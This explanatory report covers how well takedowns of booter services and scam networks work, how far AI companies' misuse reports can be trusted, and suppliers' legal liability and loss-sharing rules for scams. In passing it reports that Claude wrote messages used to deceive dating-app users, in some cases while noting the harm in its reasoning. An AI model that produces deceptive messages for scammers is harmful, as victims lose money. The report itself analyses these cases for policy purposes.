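The best evidence about takedowns comes from "booters", websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription costs about $10 to $20, and many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters resemble the suppliers in a scam because they sell one technical service to many people who have little skill.

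Researchers can also record many of the attacks directly. These attacks bounce traffic off badly configured machines on the internet, and some pass through decoys that researchers have set up. The resulting counts don't depend on what criminals, police or companies choose to report.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used such counts to estimate how far attacks fell below the expected number after each police action. They fitted a statistical model to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and for seasonal changes such as school holidays. The model uses the logarithm of the number of attacks, so a coefficient of −0.393 multiplies the expected number by e^−0.393, or about 0.68, which is a fall of 32%.

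| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its section for attack services, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, amid other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
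| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

There was no control group, so something else could have caused these falls. Comparing countries helps to check this. The seizure of Webstresser reduced attacks on the United States and Germany but had no significant effect on attacks on Russia, where users had less reason to fear arrest. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation.

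Closing the forum section where many booters advertised had the longest-lasting effect. Warning customers also looked promising. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that the attacks these services sell are illegal. Attacks on Britain stopped growing, while attacks on the United States continued to rise. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but the apparent effect vanished shortly after the advertisements ended.

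Researchers can miss displacement if they count only one kind of crime. After the FBI's action, the attacks recorded by the decoys levelled off. But the attack counts published by the booters began to rise again in March 2019, when one of the seized services returned under a similar name. Collier and colleagues think the booters were moving to attack methods that the decoys can't detect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), another study of the same FBI action, identified 58 booter addresses under .com, .net and .org alone, so customers of the 15 seized ones had plenty of alternatives.

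### Back online in a day

Vu and colleagues studied a much larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Police seized 13 more in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them they were breaking the law. The researchers hosted the page that police redirected visitors to, so they could count how many people still tried to reach the seized sites.

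More than half of the booters from the first round of takedowns returned, after a median of one day. All of those from the second round returned, after a median of two days. These return rates understate the campaign's effect, because the new sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than the old ones, even though they looked almost the same. Even when a site is copied within a day, customers still have to find the copy and trust it.

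The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first round and hardly at all after the second. The effect lasted about six weeks at most. Since the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, many customers must have gone to other booters or methods. Discussions on forums and Telegram were a little more encouraging for the police, because users felt less safe and some operators left the business.

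An AI company that bans a scam network is in a similar position to someone watching one seized website. It sees its former customer's traffic disappear and may reasonably count the ban as a success. But the total harm could return to its old level within weeks, as the number of attacks did, and the company would have no way of knowing.

Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, which gave them unusually good data but also an interest in the result. Bias seems unlikely, because their main finding is unflattering to the campaign. Whether the results apply to scams is more uncertain. A teenager who pays $20 to disrupt a game may give up after one frightening message, but the managers of a scam compound have far more money at stake and already know that they are breaking the law.

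### Payments, hosting and buildings

Blocking payments seems to hurt criminals more than taking down their websites. Around 2011, researchers bought medicines, software and imitation watches from sites that advertised through spam, using prepaid Visa cards. They traced 76 purchases to 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam the researchers had collected.

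Websites were also concentrated among a few companies, but their owners could move them easily. A new web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and hosting started at about $30 a month. Getting a new account to accept card payments took at least five days and required a willing bank. Further orders over the next four months showed that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new. This was an estimate of the effect of blocking the banks, which nobody had yet done.

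PayPal later closed accounts belonging to booters. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used a leaked database from vDOS, one of these booters, to see how its customers reacted. vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but few of its PayPal customers followed (Collier and colleagues cite 11%). Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

Scam victims may be easier to move to a new payment method than vDOS's customers were. A customer who finds Bitcoin inconvenient can give up, but the scammers in "Wrong Number" told a target how to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and where to send it. Payment companies that serve criminals have also adapted. Investigators place test orders to identify a seller's bank, and McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how these companies began to screen out such orders while letting real customers pay.

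A scammer who loses an account with a model provider can often replace it the same day, from a reseller if necessary. In that respect the account is more like web hosting than a bank account, which is a reason to expect little from bans alone. Closing a reseller with many criminal customers might achieve more, as closing the HackForums section did, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Even scam compounds move. New ones appeared in Myanmar after the crackdown of autumn 2025, and the satellite images of these compounds are good evidence because they don't rely on anyone's claims. But a count of new compounds doesn't show how many people work in them or how many old ones closed, so total capacity could have risen or fallen.

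In May 2026 an American task force worked with Meta, Google, SpaceX and others for four days against scam networks in Southeast Asia. According to the Associated Press, they disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, seized satellite terminals and took servers offline. Cutting scammers off from several suppliers at once should make it harder for them to recover, because they have to rebuild everything at the same time. However, the number of accounts disrupted only measures effort, and the scammers may have barely noticed the loss if many of those accounts were spares.

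### How far can we trust the reports?

Reports by AI companies are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists and of how it works, but weak evidence of how common it is or how much a ban reduces it. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic picks notable or novel ones. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but didn't say how many others it had banned without reporting them or how many it thought it had missed.

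Both companies report some failures, even though leaving them out could help their reputations. Anthropic acknowledged that its ban had not stopped the Malian platform, and that the developer of the life-sciences platform was back within days. These admissions make the reports more believable, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate a failure rate.

Outside researchers can correct mistakes when a campaign leaves public traces. In 2024 OpenAI rated "Stop News" at 3 on its six-point scale of influence, largely because several British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites. OpenAI then lowered its rating. Outside researchers could not check a private romance scam in the same way, because only the victim,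 the scammer and a few companies can see the messages.

The companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic published an outline of how the dating studio had deceived app reviewers, but gave the names of the apps' publishers only to Apple and Google. The stores could use those names to look for the studio's other apps, while publishing them might have shown the studio which accounts to abandon. OpenAI blacks out names in the documents it publishes, and some of those names belong to victims. Criminals also seem to follow public discussion of how to recognise AI writing. According to OpenAI, a Cambodian network told ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text after people online had spent months treating them as a sign of AI.

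These reasons apply much less to totals. A company could publish how many scam networks it banned in a year and how many it found using its models again within three months, without revealing how it caught any of them. It could also publish the median time between a network's first scam-related request and the ban. Criminals might use that figure to plan how many accounts they need, but they can already estimate it from how long their own accounts last.

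The number of missed networks is harder to find, but two companies could estimate it together. Suppose an AI company finds 60 scam networks that use its model, a messaging company separately finds 50 that use the same model, and 20 are on both lists. The AI company has found 20 of the messaging company's 50, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all such networks, there are about 150 in total and it has missed 90. Biologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low if large networks are easier for both companies to find, and the method fails if the companies have already shared leads.

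Losses prevented are the most useful figure and the hardest to measure, because a provider can't ethically leave some scams running as a control group. But companies rarely act on the same day, so the interval between their actions could serve as a natural experiment. If OpenAI bans a network on Monday and WhatsApp closes its groups on Thursday, WhatsApp can check how many messages the scammers sent in between and how many new targets replied. If those numbers hardly changed after Monday, the scammers didn't need ChatGPT very much, or had replaced it within three days.

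## When is a supplier legally liable for its customers' crimes?

A model provider that leaves a scammer's account open may be ignoring its own policy without breaking any law. To recover money from the provider, a victim has to persuade a court either that the provider shares responsibility for the scammer's fraud, which lawyers call secondary liability, or that the provider itself did something wrong. No American court seems to have ruled yet on a scam victim's claim against a model provider. But since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases about companies whose customers broke the law, and the companies won all three.

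### Aiding and abetting

Linda Hamilton kept the books for her partner, Bernard Welch, who went out most evenings and came home with jewellery and antiques. Her records listed the customers who paid him but no payments to suppliers. When Welch killed a man during a burglary, a federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she wasn't there and may not have known about it. That decision, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), is still the leading American case on civil liability for helping someone else commit a wrong. It requires three things:

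1. The person who received the help committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The helper was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful.
3. The helper knowingly gave substantial assistance to the wrongful act.

Courts decide whether help was substantial by looking at the kind of wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer, and the helper's state of mind.

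In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) applied this test to social media. A gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The court found that these allegations met the first two requirements but not the third. The companies had treated ISIS like any of their billion-plus other users, and their algorithms recommended its videos like any other content.

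The court described knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale. A plaintiff needs less evidence that the helper meant to further the wrong if the help was direct and unusual, and much more if it was remote. The helper must also have assisted the particular wrong that injured the plaintiff, unless the help was so pervasive that it supported everything the wrongdoer did, as Hamilton's bookkeeping supported every burglary.

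A model provider can be more directly involved in the wrong than Twitter was. Nobody alleged that the gunman had even used the platforms, whereas Claude wrote many of the messages that kept people paying on the Chinese dating apps. The court also relied on the platforms having merely failed to act, and writing a message is harder to describe that way. But a model provider may know less than Twitter, which allegedly knew that ISIS was using its service. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it knew about the dating studio before its investigation.

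Mexico's government made a similar argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. It sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. But the makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico neither named the dealers nor showed that the makers knew who they were. The court said an "ordinary merchant" isn't liable merely because he knows that some customers will commit crimes. To be liable, he has to promote the crime and "make it his own".

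An AI provider that sells through resellers is in much the same position as a gun maker, since each has an independent business between it and the criminal. However, a special statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over the criminal misuse of their products, and AI companies have no equivalent.

In both cases the court contrasted the defendants with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it upheld in 1943. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much of the drug. It gave him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

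AI companies also give discounts to large customers. A standard discount open to everyone would hardly count as special treatment, but a deal that a salesperson negotiated with a customer after a warning about that customer might.

### Cox and its 163,148 warnings

In roughly two years, Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, received 163,148 notices, each reporting that someone had used a particular connection to share music illegally. During that time it cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox says its warnings and temporary suspensions ended 98% of the piracy identified to it. A jury still awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

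In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

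Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was far too narrow. Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells a company he needs a new internet connection because another company cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new company can sell him one without risking liability.

She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting available in copyright cases. Cox would still not have been liable, because the notices identified only an internet connection, which a family, a hospital or a smaller internet company's customers might share, and Cox couldn't tell who was responsible. That reasoning would help a model provider more if its customer is a reseller than if its customer is a single scam office.

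None of the three rulings directly governs an ordinary scam. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes *Cox* as clarifying a copyright standard. *Taamneh* interprets an antiterrorism statute, and Justice Jackson warned there that its general principles might not apply in other areas. A scam victim would usually sue for aiding and abetting fraud under state law, where courts often require actual knowledge of the fraud. State judges may still find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive. If they do, a supplier that serves everyone alike would not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some of its customers are criminals and doing less than it could to find them.

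### Negligence and product liability

A victim can win a negligence claim without proving the provider's intent. He has to show that the provider owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Even if the but-for test is met, someone else's deliberate crime can break the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that gives a guest's key to a stranger can't avoid liability by blaming the thief. A model provider would also struggle to argue that fraud was unforeseeable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports about it.

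The duty of care is a bigger obstacle, because companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from their customers. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a bank owed no duty to the victim of a fraudster who had used an account there, because the victim wasn't the bank's customer. An Indonesian who lost money to Date Bait and never used ChatGPT would have the same difficulty suing OpenAI. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, because one careless act can cost many strangers money.

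The Supreme Court hasn't ruled out this kind of liability. In *Taamneh*, it found no established duty to cut off customers after discovering their crimes, but said one might exist in some situations. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the court didn't need to consider whether the gun makers were negligent.

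Product liability is less promising. It mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and the victim must show that the model is a product, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Proving a defect would be difficult, since a model that accurately translates "Did you sleep well?" has worked correctly. The victim would have to argue that a reasonable design would detect scammers better.

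Recent lawsuits about chatbots support this route less than they may appear to. Wondrasek describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) as the first federal ruling to treat AI output as a company's own product. That case arose from the suicide of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot, and concerned what the chatbot itself said to him. It did not involve a customer using the chatbot to commit a crime. A company's liability for its model's unintended behaviour doesn't imply that it is also liable for a fraud that a customer planned.

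### The Rytr case

The closest American precedent on AI and deceptive customers is the case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr of violating the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC said that the feature could write genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands, and that its "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers.

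The FTC relied on an old doctrine under which a company breaks the law if it gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public. It also called Rytr's service unfair because the service could generate reviews without regard to their accuracy. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

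Ferguson became the FTC's chairman under President Trump, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled the order. Inside Privacy calls this the first FTC action to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also argues that Rytr never broke the law. In its original complaint, the FTC didn't allege that anybody had published a false review written with the tool, offered no evidence of substantial injury to consumers, and admitted that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper or typewriters.

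The FTC's 2024 case had a serious weakness because it didn't identify a single fake review that had been published. The comparison with pencils is a less convincing objection, because a pencil doesn't invent the details of a holiday or a meal. No one has personally tried tens of thousands of products, so a subscriber who orders that many reviews resembles the doctor with his morphine, though the subscriber might be a marketing agency drafting text for real customers to correct. The numbers were a good reason to find out what the heaviest users did with their reviews, but the FTC doesn't seem to have had that evidence when it brought the case.

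The doctrine survived. The 2025 order lists at least three situations in which it may still apply:

- The supplier itself provides deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, reads the order as leaving only the last of these, but the order's text is broader. "Reason to know" can cover a company that overlooked obvious signs, so it reaches further than the Supreme Court's tests for accomplices. Victims can't sue under the FTC Act, however, so they depend on the agency's willingness to act. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner". A later commission could take a different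 view, since no court has ruled on the case.

### Does Section 230 protect AI output?

American websites usually aren't liable for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create.

Section 230 probably doesn't cover text that a model composes, but the courts haven't settled the question. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that it "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content, and noted that Character.AI hadn't used it to defend itself against a lawsuit over its chatbot.

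The most relevant rulings since then concern scam advertisements on Facebook for Chinese penny stocks. In this kind of scam, known as a "pump and dump", the organisers talk up a cheap share and then sell it to their victims. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two decisions from March. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the company's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs complained mainly about the algorithms that spread the advertisements.

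Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the *Bouck* reasoning unprecedented among courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal court region that includes California. But in June the court dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law overrode the plaintiffs' claims, so it never decided whether Meta's AI had written the advertisements. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), recent cases suggest that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least at an early stage.

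Whether Section 230 protects a provider may depend on what its model did. The provider has a better argument that the information came from someone else if the model translated a scammer's messages than if it wrote a dating persona's replies, which are largely the model's own work. Even if the provider loses that protection, the victim still has to prove aiding and abetting, negligence or some other wrong.

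### The lawsuit against Meta

In April, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a class action against Meta over scam advertisements that doesn't require proof that Meta helped a scammer. The federation sued in Washington, D.C., under the city's consumer protection law, and accuses Meta of misleading Facebook users about how hard it fights these advertisements. The alleged wrong is Meta's own deception, so the case doesn't depend on what Meta knew about any individual fraud. The federation wants damages, the profits Meta made illegally, and a court order to stop the practice.

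The complaint, which relies partly on internal documents, alleges that Meta expected more than 10% of its 2024 earnings, about $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. It also alleges that Meta charged higher prices to advertisers it considered risky instead of banning them. Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs, adds on its case page, *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, that Meta kept showing these advertisements to the users most likely to respond. The federation also accuses Meta of playing down the scale of the fraud, according to CBS News' *Meta failed to protect social media users from scam ads, lawsuit alleges*. Meta responds that the claims "misrepresent" its work and that it will fight them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer group sues Meta over alleged failure to curb scam ads*.

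The federation overstates the money made from scam advertisements. In its announcement it puts the figure at $16 billion, but by its own account that total also includes gambling and prohibited goods.

Either side could cite the higher price. It suggests that Meta could tell risky advertisers from ordinary ones and treated them differently, which Twitter hadn't done with ISIS. But charging more usually discourages buying, whereas Direct Sales offered its best customer a discount.

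A model provider could face a similar claim if it exaggerated its efforts against fraud. But the claim fits Meta better because the people who see scam advertisements on Facebook are Meta's own users. Most victims of a scammer who uses ChatGPT have no dealings with OpenAI, so they would find it harder to argue that OpenAI's promises misled them.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI companies but doesn't itself entitle victims to compensation. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Its rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to design chatbots and similar systems to let users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An app like the Chinese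 studio's would clearly break that rule, but the duty falls on the app's supplier, which may not be the company that supplies the model.

The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although courts can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect contributed to the damage, the actions of a third party, such as a scammer, don't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

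Most scam victims will still get nothing under the directive, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A victim who developed a recognised psychological illness because of a romance scam could in principle claim for the illness, but not for the money he sent. He would also have to prove that the model was defective.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving claims for financial losses mostly to each country's own law.

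### Three providers compared

The table applies these rules to three suppliers. The first, like Anthropic in the dating case, answered a prompt that read like ordinary roleplay. The second is a hypothetical image company that kept making avatars for the studio after receiving Anthropic's warning. The third is the seller of the Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. The entries are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of the three.

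| Legal route | Served an ordinary roleplay prompt | Was warned and carried on | Sold software tailored to scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Very unlikely | Uncertain | Likely |
| The *Cox* test, if courts extended it to fraud | No liability | Probably no liability | Liability |
| Negligence | Weak claim | Clearer carelessness, but a doubtful duty | Strong evidence of carelessness, but a doubtful duty |
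| Product liability, US or EU | Unlikely for lost money | Unlikely for lost money | Unlikely for lost money |
| FTC "means and instrumentalities" | Unlikely without clear warning signs | Likely | Likely |

The first provider's defence depends on what counts as knowledge. In some conversations Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, and Anthropic's servers may have held other evidence of deception. American law generally attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, but under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* a computer program isn't an agent whose knowledge could count this way.

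In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a pension case, the Supreme Court held that a man didn't have "actual knowledge" of information merely because he had received it. A court might therefore decide that storing a customer's requests didn't give Anthropic actual knowledge of the fraud. "Reason to know" is a lower standard, and a stored request to list users who suspected they were talking to a bot could be important evidence under it.

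The second provider's liability depends largely on what the warning said. A message that an account "looks suspicious" establishes very little. If the message names the app and explains that most of its supposedly human members are bots, the company knows who is doing wrong and how, which Mexico couldn't show about the gun makers. But the Supreme Court doubted in Mexico's case that selling to a known offender on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough. Supplying an avatar is also a small contribution. On the sliding scale from *Taamneh*, a company that kept writing the personas' messages after the same warning would be at greater risk of liability than one that kept making their avatars.

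The third provider has the weakest defence because it advertises the unlawful purpose. KT Smart Translation and 007TG's programs are harder cases because translators and shared inboxes have many lawful uses, so neither would meet the "tailored" part of the *Cox* test. A plaintiff would instead need evidence that the sellers encouraged fraud, such as messages to customers in the compounds.

However, a victim who wins a lawsuit against such a seller may collect very little, because the seller may be an anonymous person on Telegram or a company that has shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic have known addresses and plenty of money, so they are attractive to sue even where the legal case against them is weaker.

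### Is it safer not to look?

If liability depends on knowledge, a company might prefer not to investigate its customers. Early internet services faced a similar incentive. In 1991 a federal court dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed what appeared on its service. Four years later a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in part to remove this penalty for moderating.

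AI providers should have little incentive to avoid investigating most scammers. A provider that discovers a fraudster can ban him and avoid responsibility for what he does next, so knowing about him creates a legal risk only if the provider wants to keep him as a customer. Few companies would risk a lawsuit for a $20 subscription. The incentive is stronger when the customer is a reseller that pays $5 million a year and has a few scammers among thousands of honest users, because investigating it might force the provider to choose between losing the income and accepting the legal risk.

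Uncertain evidence creates a more common problem. In the earlier example, only about one in twelve of the detector's flags was correct, so a single flag isn't knowledge in the ordinary sense. But a victim's lawyer would show the jury the one flag on the account used to rob the victim, and the provider would have to explain why it did nothing. If courts treated every flag as knowledge, the provider could protect itself by banning every flagged account or switching the detector off.

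Switching off a scam detector would also carry legal risk, because the law treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's definition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe it highly probable that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. A provider that turned off a detector because it kept finding scammers could well meet that definition, though one that never built a detector probably wouldn't.

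*Cox* creates the opposite problem. If knowledge alone can't make a company liable, the company can investigate freely but has no legal reason to act on what it finds. Congress had tried to give internet companies a reason by protecting them from copyright claims if they cut off repeat offenders. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that this protection would no longer do "anything at all" if Cox won, because companies would have nothing to be protected from.

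Fear of liability hasn't stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from looking for scammers and publishing some of what they find. But it may be one reason neither publishes how long scammers typically operate before the company bans them, since a lawyer could use a long delay as evidence of carelessness.

### Proposals to change the rules

One proposed reform is a safe harbour for AI companies that look for misuse and close the accounts of repeat offenders, similar to the one copyright law gives internet companies. Under a related protection in the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services don't lose their immunity merely because they search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, though it isn't clear that a chatbot counts as a hosting service. A safe harbour also encourages companies to do only what its conditions require. Under its own policy, the internet provider Cox could cut off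 subscribers after 13 copyright infringement notices, but it cut off very few.

A duty of care would require providers to take reasonable steps against misuse. A provider that should have checked for misuse could not then defend itself by saying it didn't know. California's legislature passed a bill with such a duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered catastrophes such as mass casualties, not ordinary scams. Lawmakers would have to define which steps against fraud are reasonable, or cautious companies might ban honest customers.

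Liability for wilful blindness would be narrower, and American law has a model for it. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids anyone to give substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or "consciously avoid[ing] knowing", that the telemarketer is breaking the rules on deception. A similar rule for AI would cover a provider that ignored warnings, but not one that in good faith failed to spot a roleplay prompt. It would do little about a company that never invested in detecting misuse.

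In 2024 the FTC proposed making it illegal to supply goods or services when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use them to impersonate people. It specifically asked about AI platforms. The agency's reversal over Rytr makes it less likely to pursue such cases against providers of general-purpose tools, although the third situation in its order uses the same standard.

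Bills in Congress have addressed the problem less directly. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, from 2023, would have removed that immunity for generative AI without creating a new duty to scam victims. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, but such a claim is better suited to harm from a model's design than to fraud by a customer.

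The most promising combination may be a "reason to know" standard with protection for companies that investigate promptly and in good faith. An uncertain flag would lead to an investigation instead of counting as proof of guilt, and a company that refused to investigate could still be liable. Each victim would still have to sue, often in another country, and prove how much of the loss the model caused. For someone who has lost a few hundred dollars, legal fees would exceed the loss.

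## Can the law divide the cost of scams among the companies involved?

A victim wouldn't need an expensive lawsuit if the law settled in advance which companies must repay him. Britain, Singapore and Australia have adopted such rules, and the European Union is introducing its own. The rules make certain companies responsible for preventing scams, for covering a share of the victim's loss, or for both. Unlike most of the fault-based claims above, they don't require the victim to prove that a company knew about the fraud.

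### Britain: two payment firms split the loss

The British scheme covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone to send money from their own account. Since October 2024, the victim's bank or other payment firm has had to refund the victim, normally within five business days, and the firm that received the money has had to cover half the refund, even if neither firm did anything wrong. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, describes the rules and their first results.

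The firms must repay up to £85,000 a claim, and the victim's firm may deduct up to £100. That firm can refuse to repay customers who weren't cautious enough, for example because they ignored a warning, unless they were too vulnerable to protect themselves. The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. This is a large gap, since scammers such as those in "Wrong Number" often ask for cryptocurrency.

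### Singapore: the bank comes first

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). It sets duties for banks, some other payment firms and mobile phone operators. After a public consultation, the regulators added a duty for financial institutions to watch for fraud, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024).

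The scheme assigns losses in a fixed order, called a "waterfall". If the bank breached any of its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator didn't, the operator pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the scheme.

Singapore's framework is narrower than the British one. It covers "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams", according to *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023), a page by IMDA, the country's telecommunications regulator. The framework helps someone whose password a thief has stolen, but not someone who sends money to a romance scammer.

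### Australia: companies in breach pay equally

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025, but most of its duties start on 31 March 2027. It covers banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms (for now, social media, messaging and internet search). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) explains that these companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. They must also handle victims' complaints. Penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

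The Australian Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) sets out how the government wants to divide losses. Companies that breached their duties would normally pay equal shares, however much each contributed to the loss. This would avoid long arguments about causation, including the calculations that Shapley's method would need. For verified losses below A$3,000, the companies would refund the victim without investigating fault, because the investigation could cost more than the refund.

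A victim who isn't satisfied can take the case to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free complaints service. Its draft rules allow compensation of up to A$1,263,000 for direct losses from one scam. But as of September 2026 the government's draft rules still had no method for dividing liability among companies, according to Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026).

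### Who repays a loss of 10,000?

The European Union is introducing rules that could make financial institutions liable for customers' losses if their fraud protections were inadequate, according to The Journal's *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act quickly on reported scam content.

Suppose a man meets "Ella" on social media, falls in love with her in a messaging app, and transfers 10,000 in local currency to an account at another bank in the same country. The scammers wrote her messages with an AI model, rented a server for her fake investment site, and bought her followers from an engagement farm.

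| Scheme | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Britain | The two banks pay £5,000 each, or £4,950 each if the victim's bank deducts £100 |
| Singapore | The victim bears all S$10,000, because he made the transfer himself |
| Australia, as proposed | Two companies in breach pay A$5,000 each, and three pay A$3,333 each; if none is in breach, the victim bears it all |
| European Union | A financial institution may have to repay him if its fraud protections were inadequate |

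In Singapore, the result would be different if a thief had stolen the man's password through a fake text that appeared to come from his bank and taken the S$10,000. The bank would owe him the full amount if it had failed in a duty, even if the mobile operator had also failed in one of its own.

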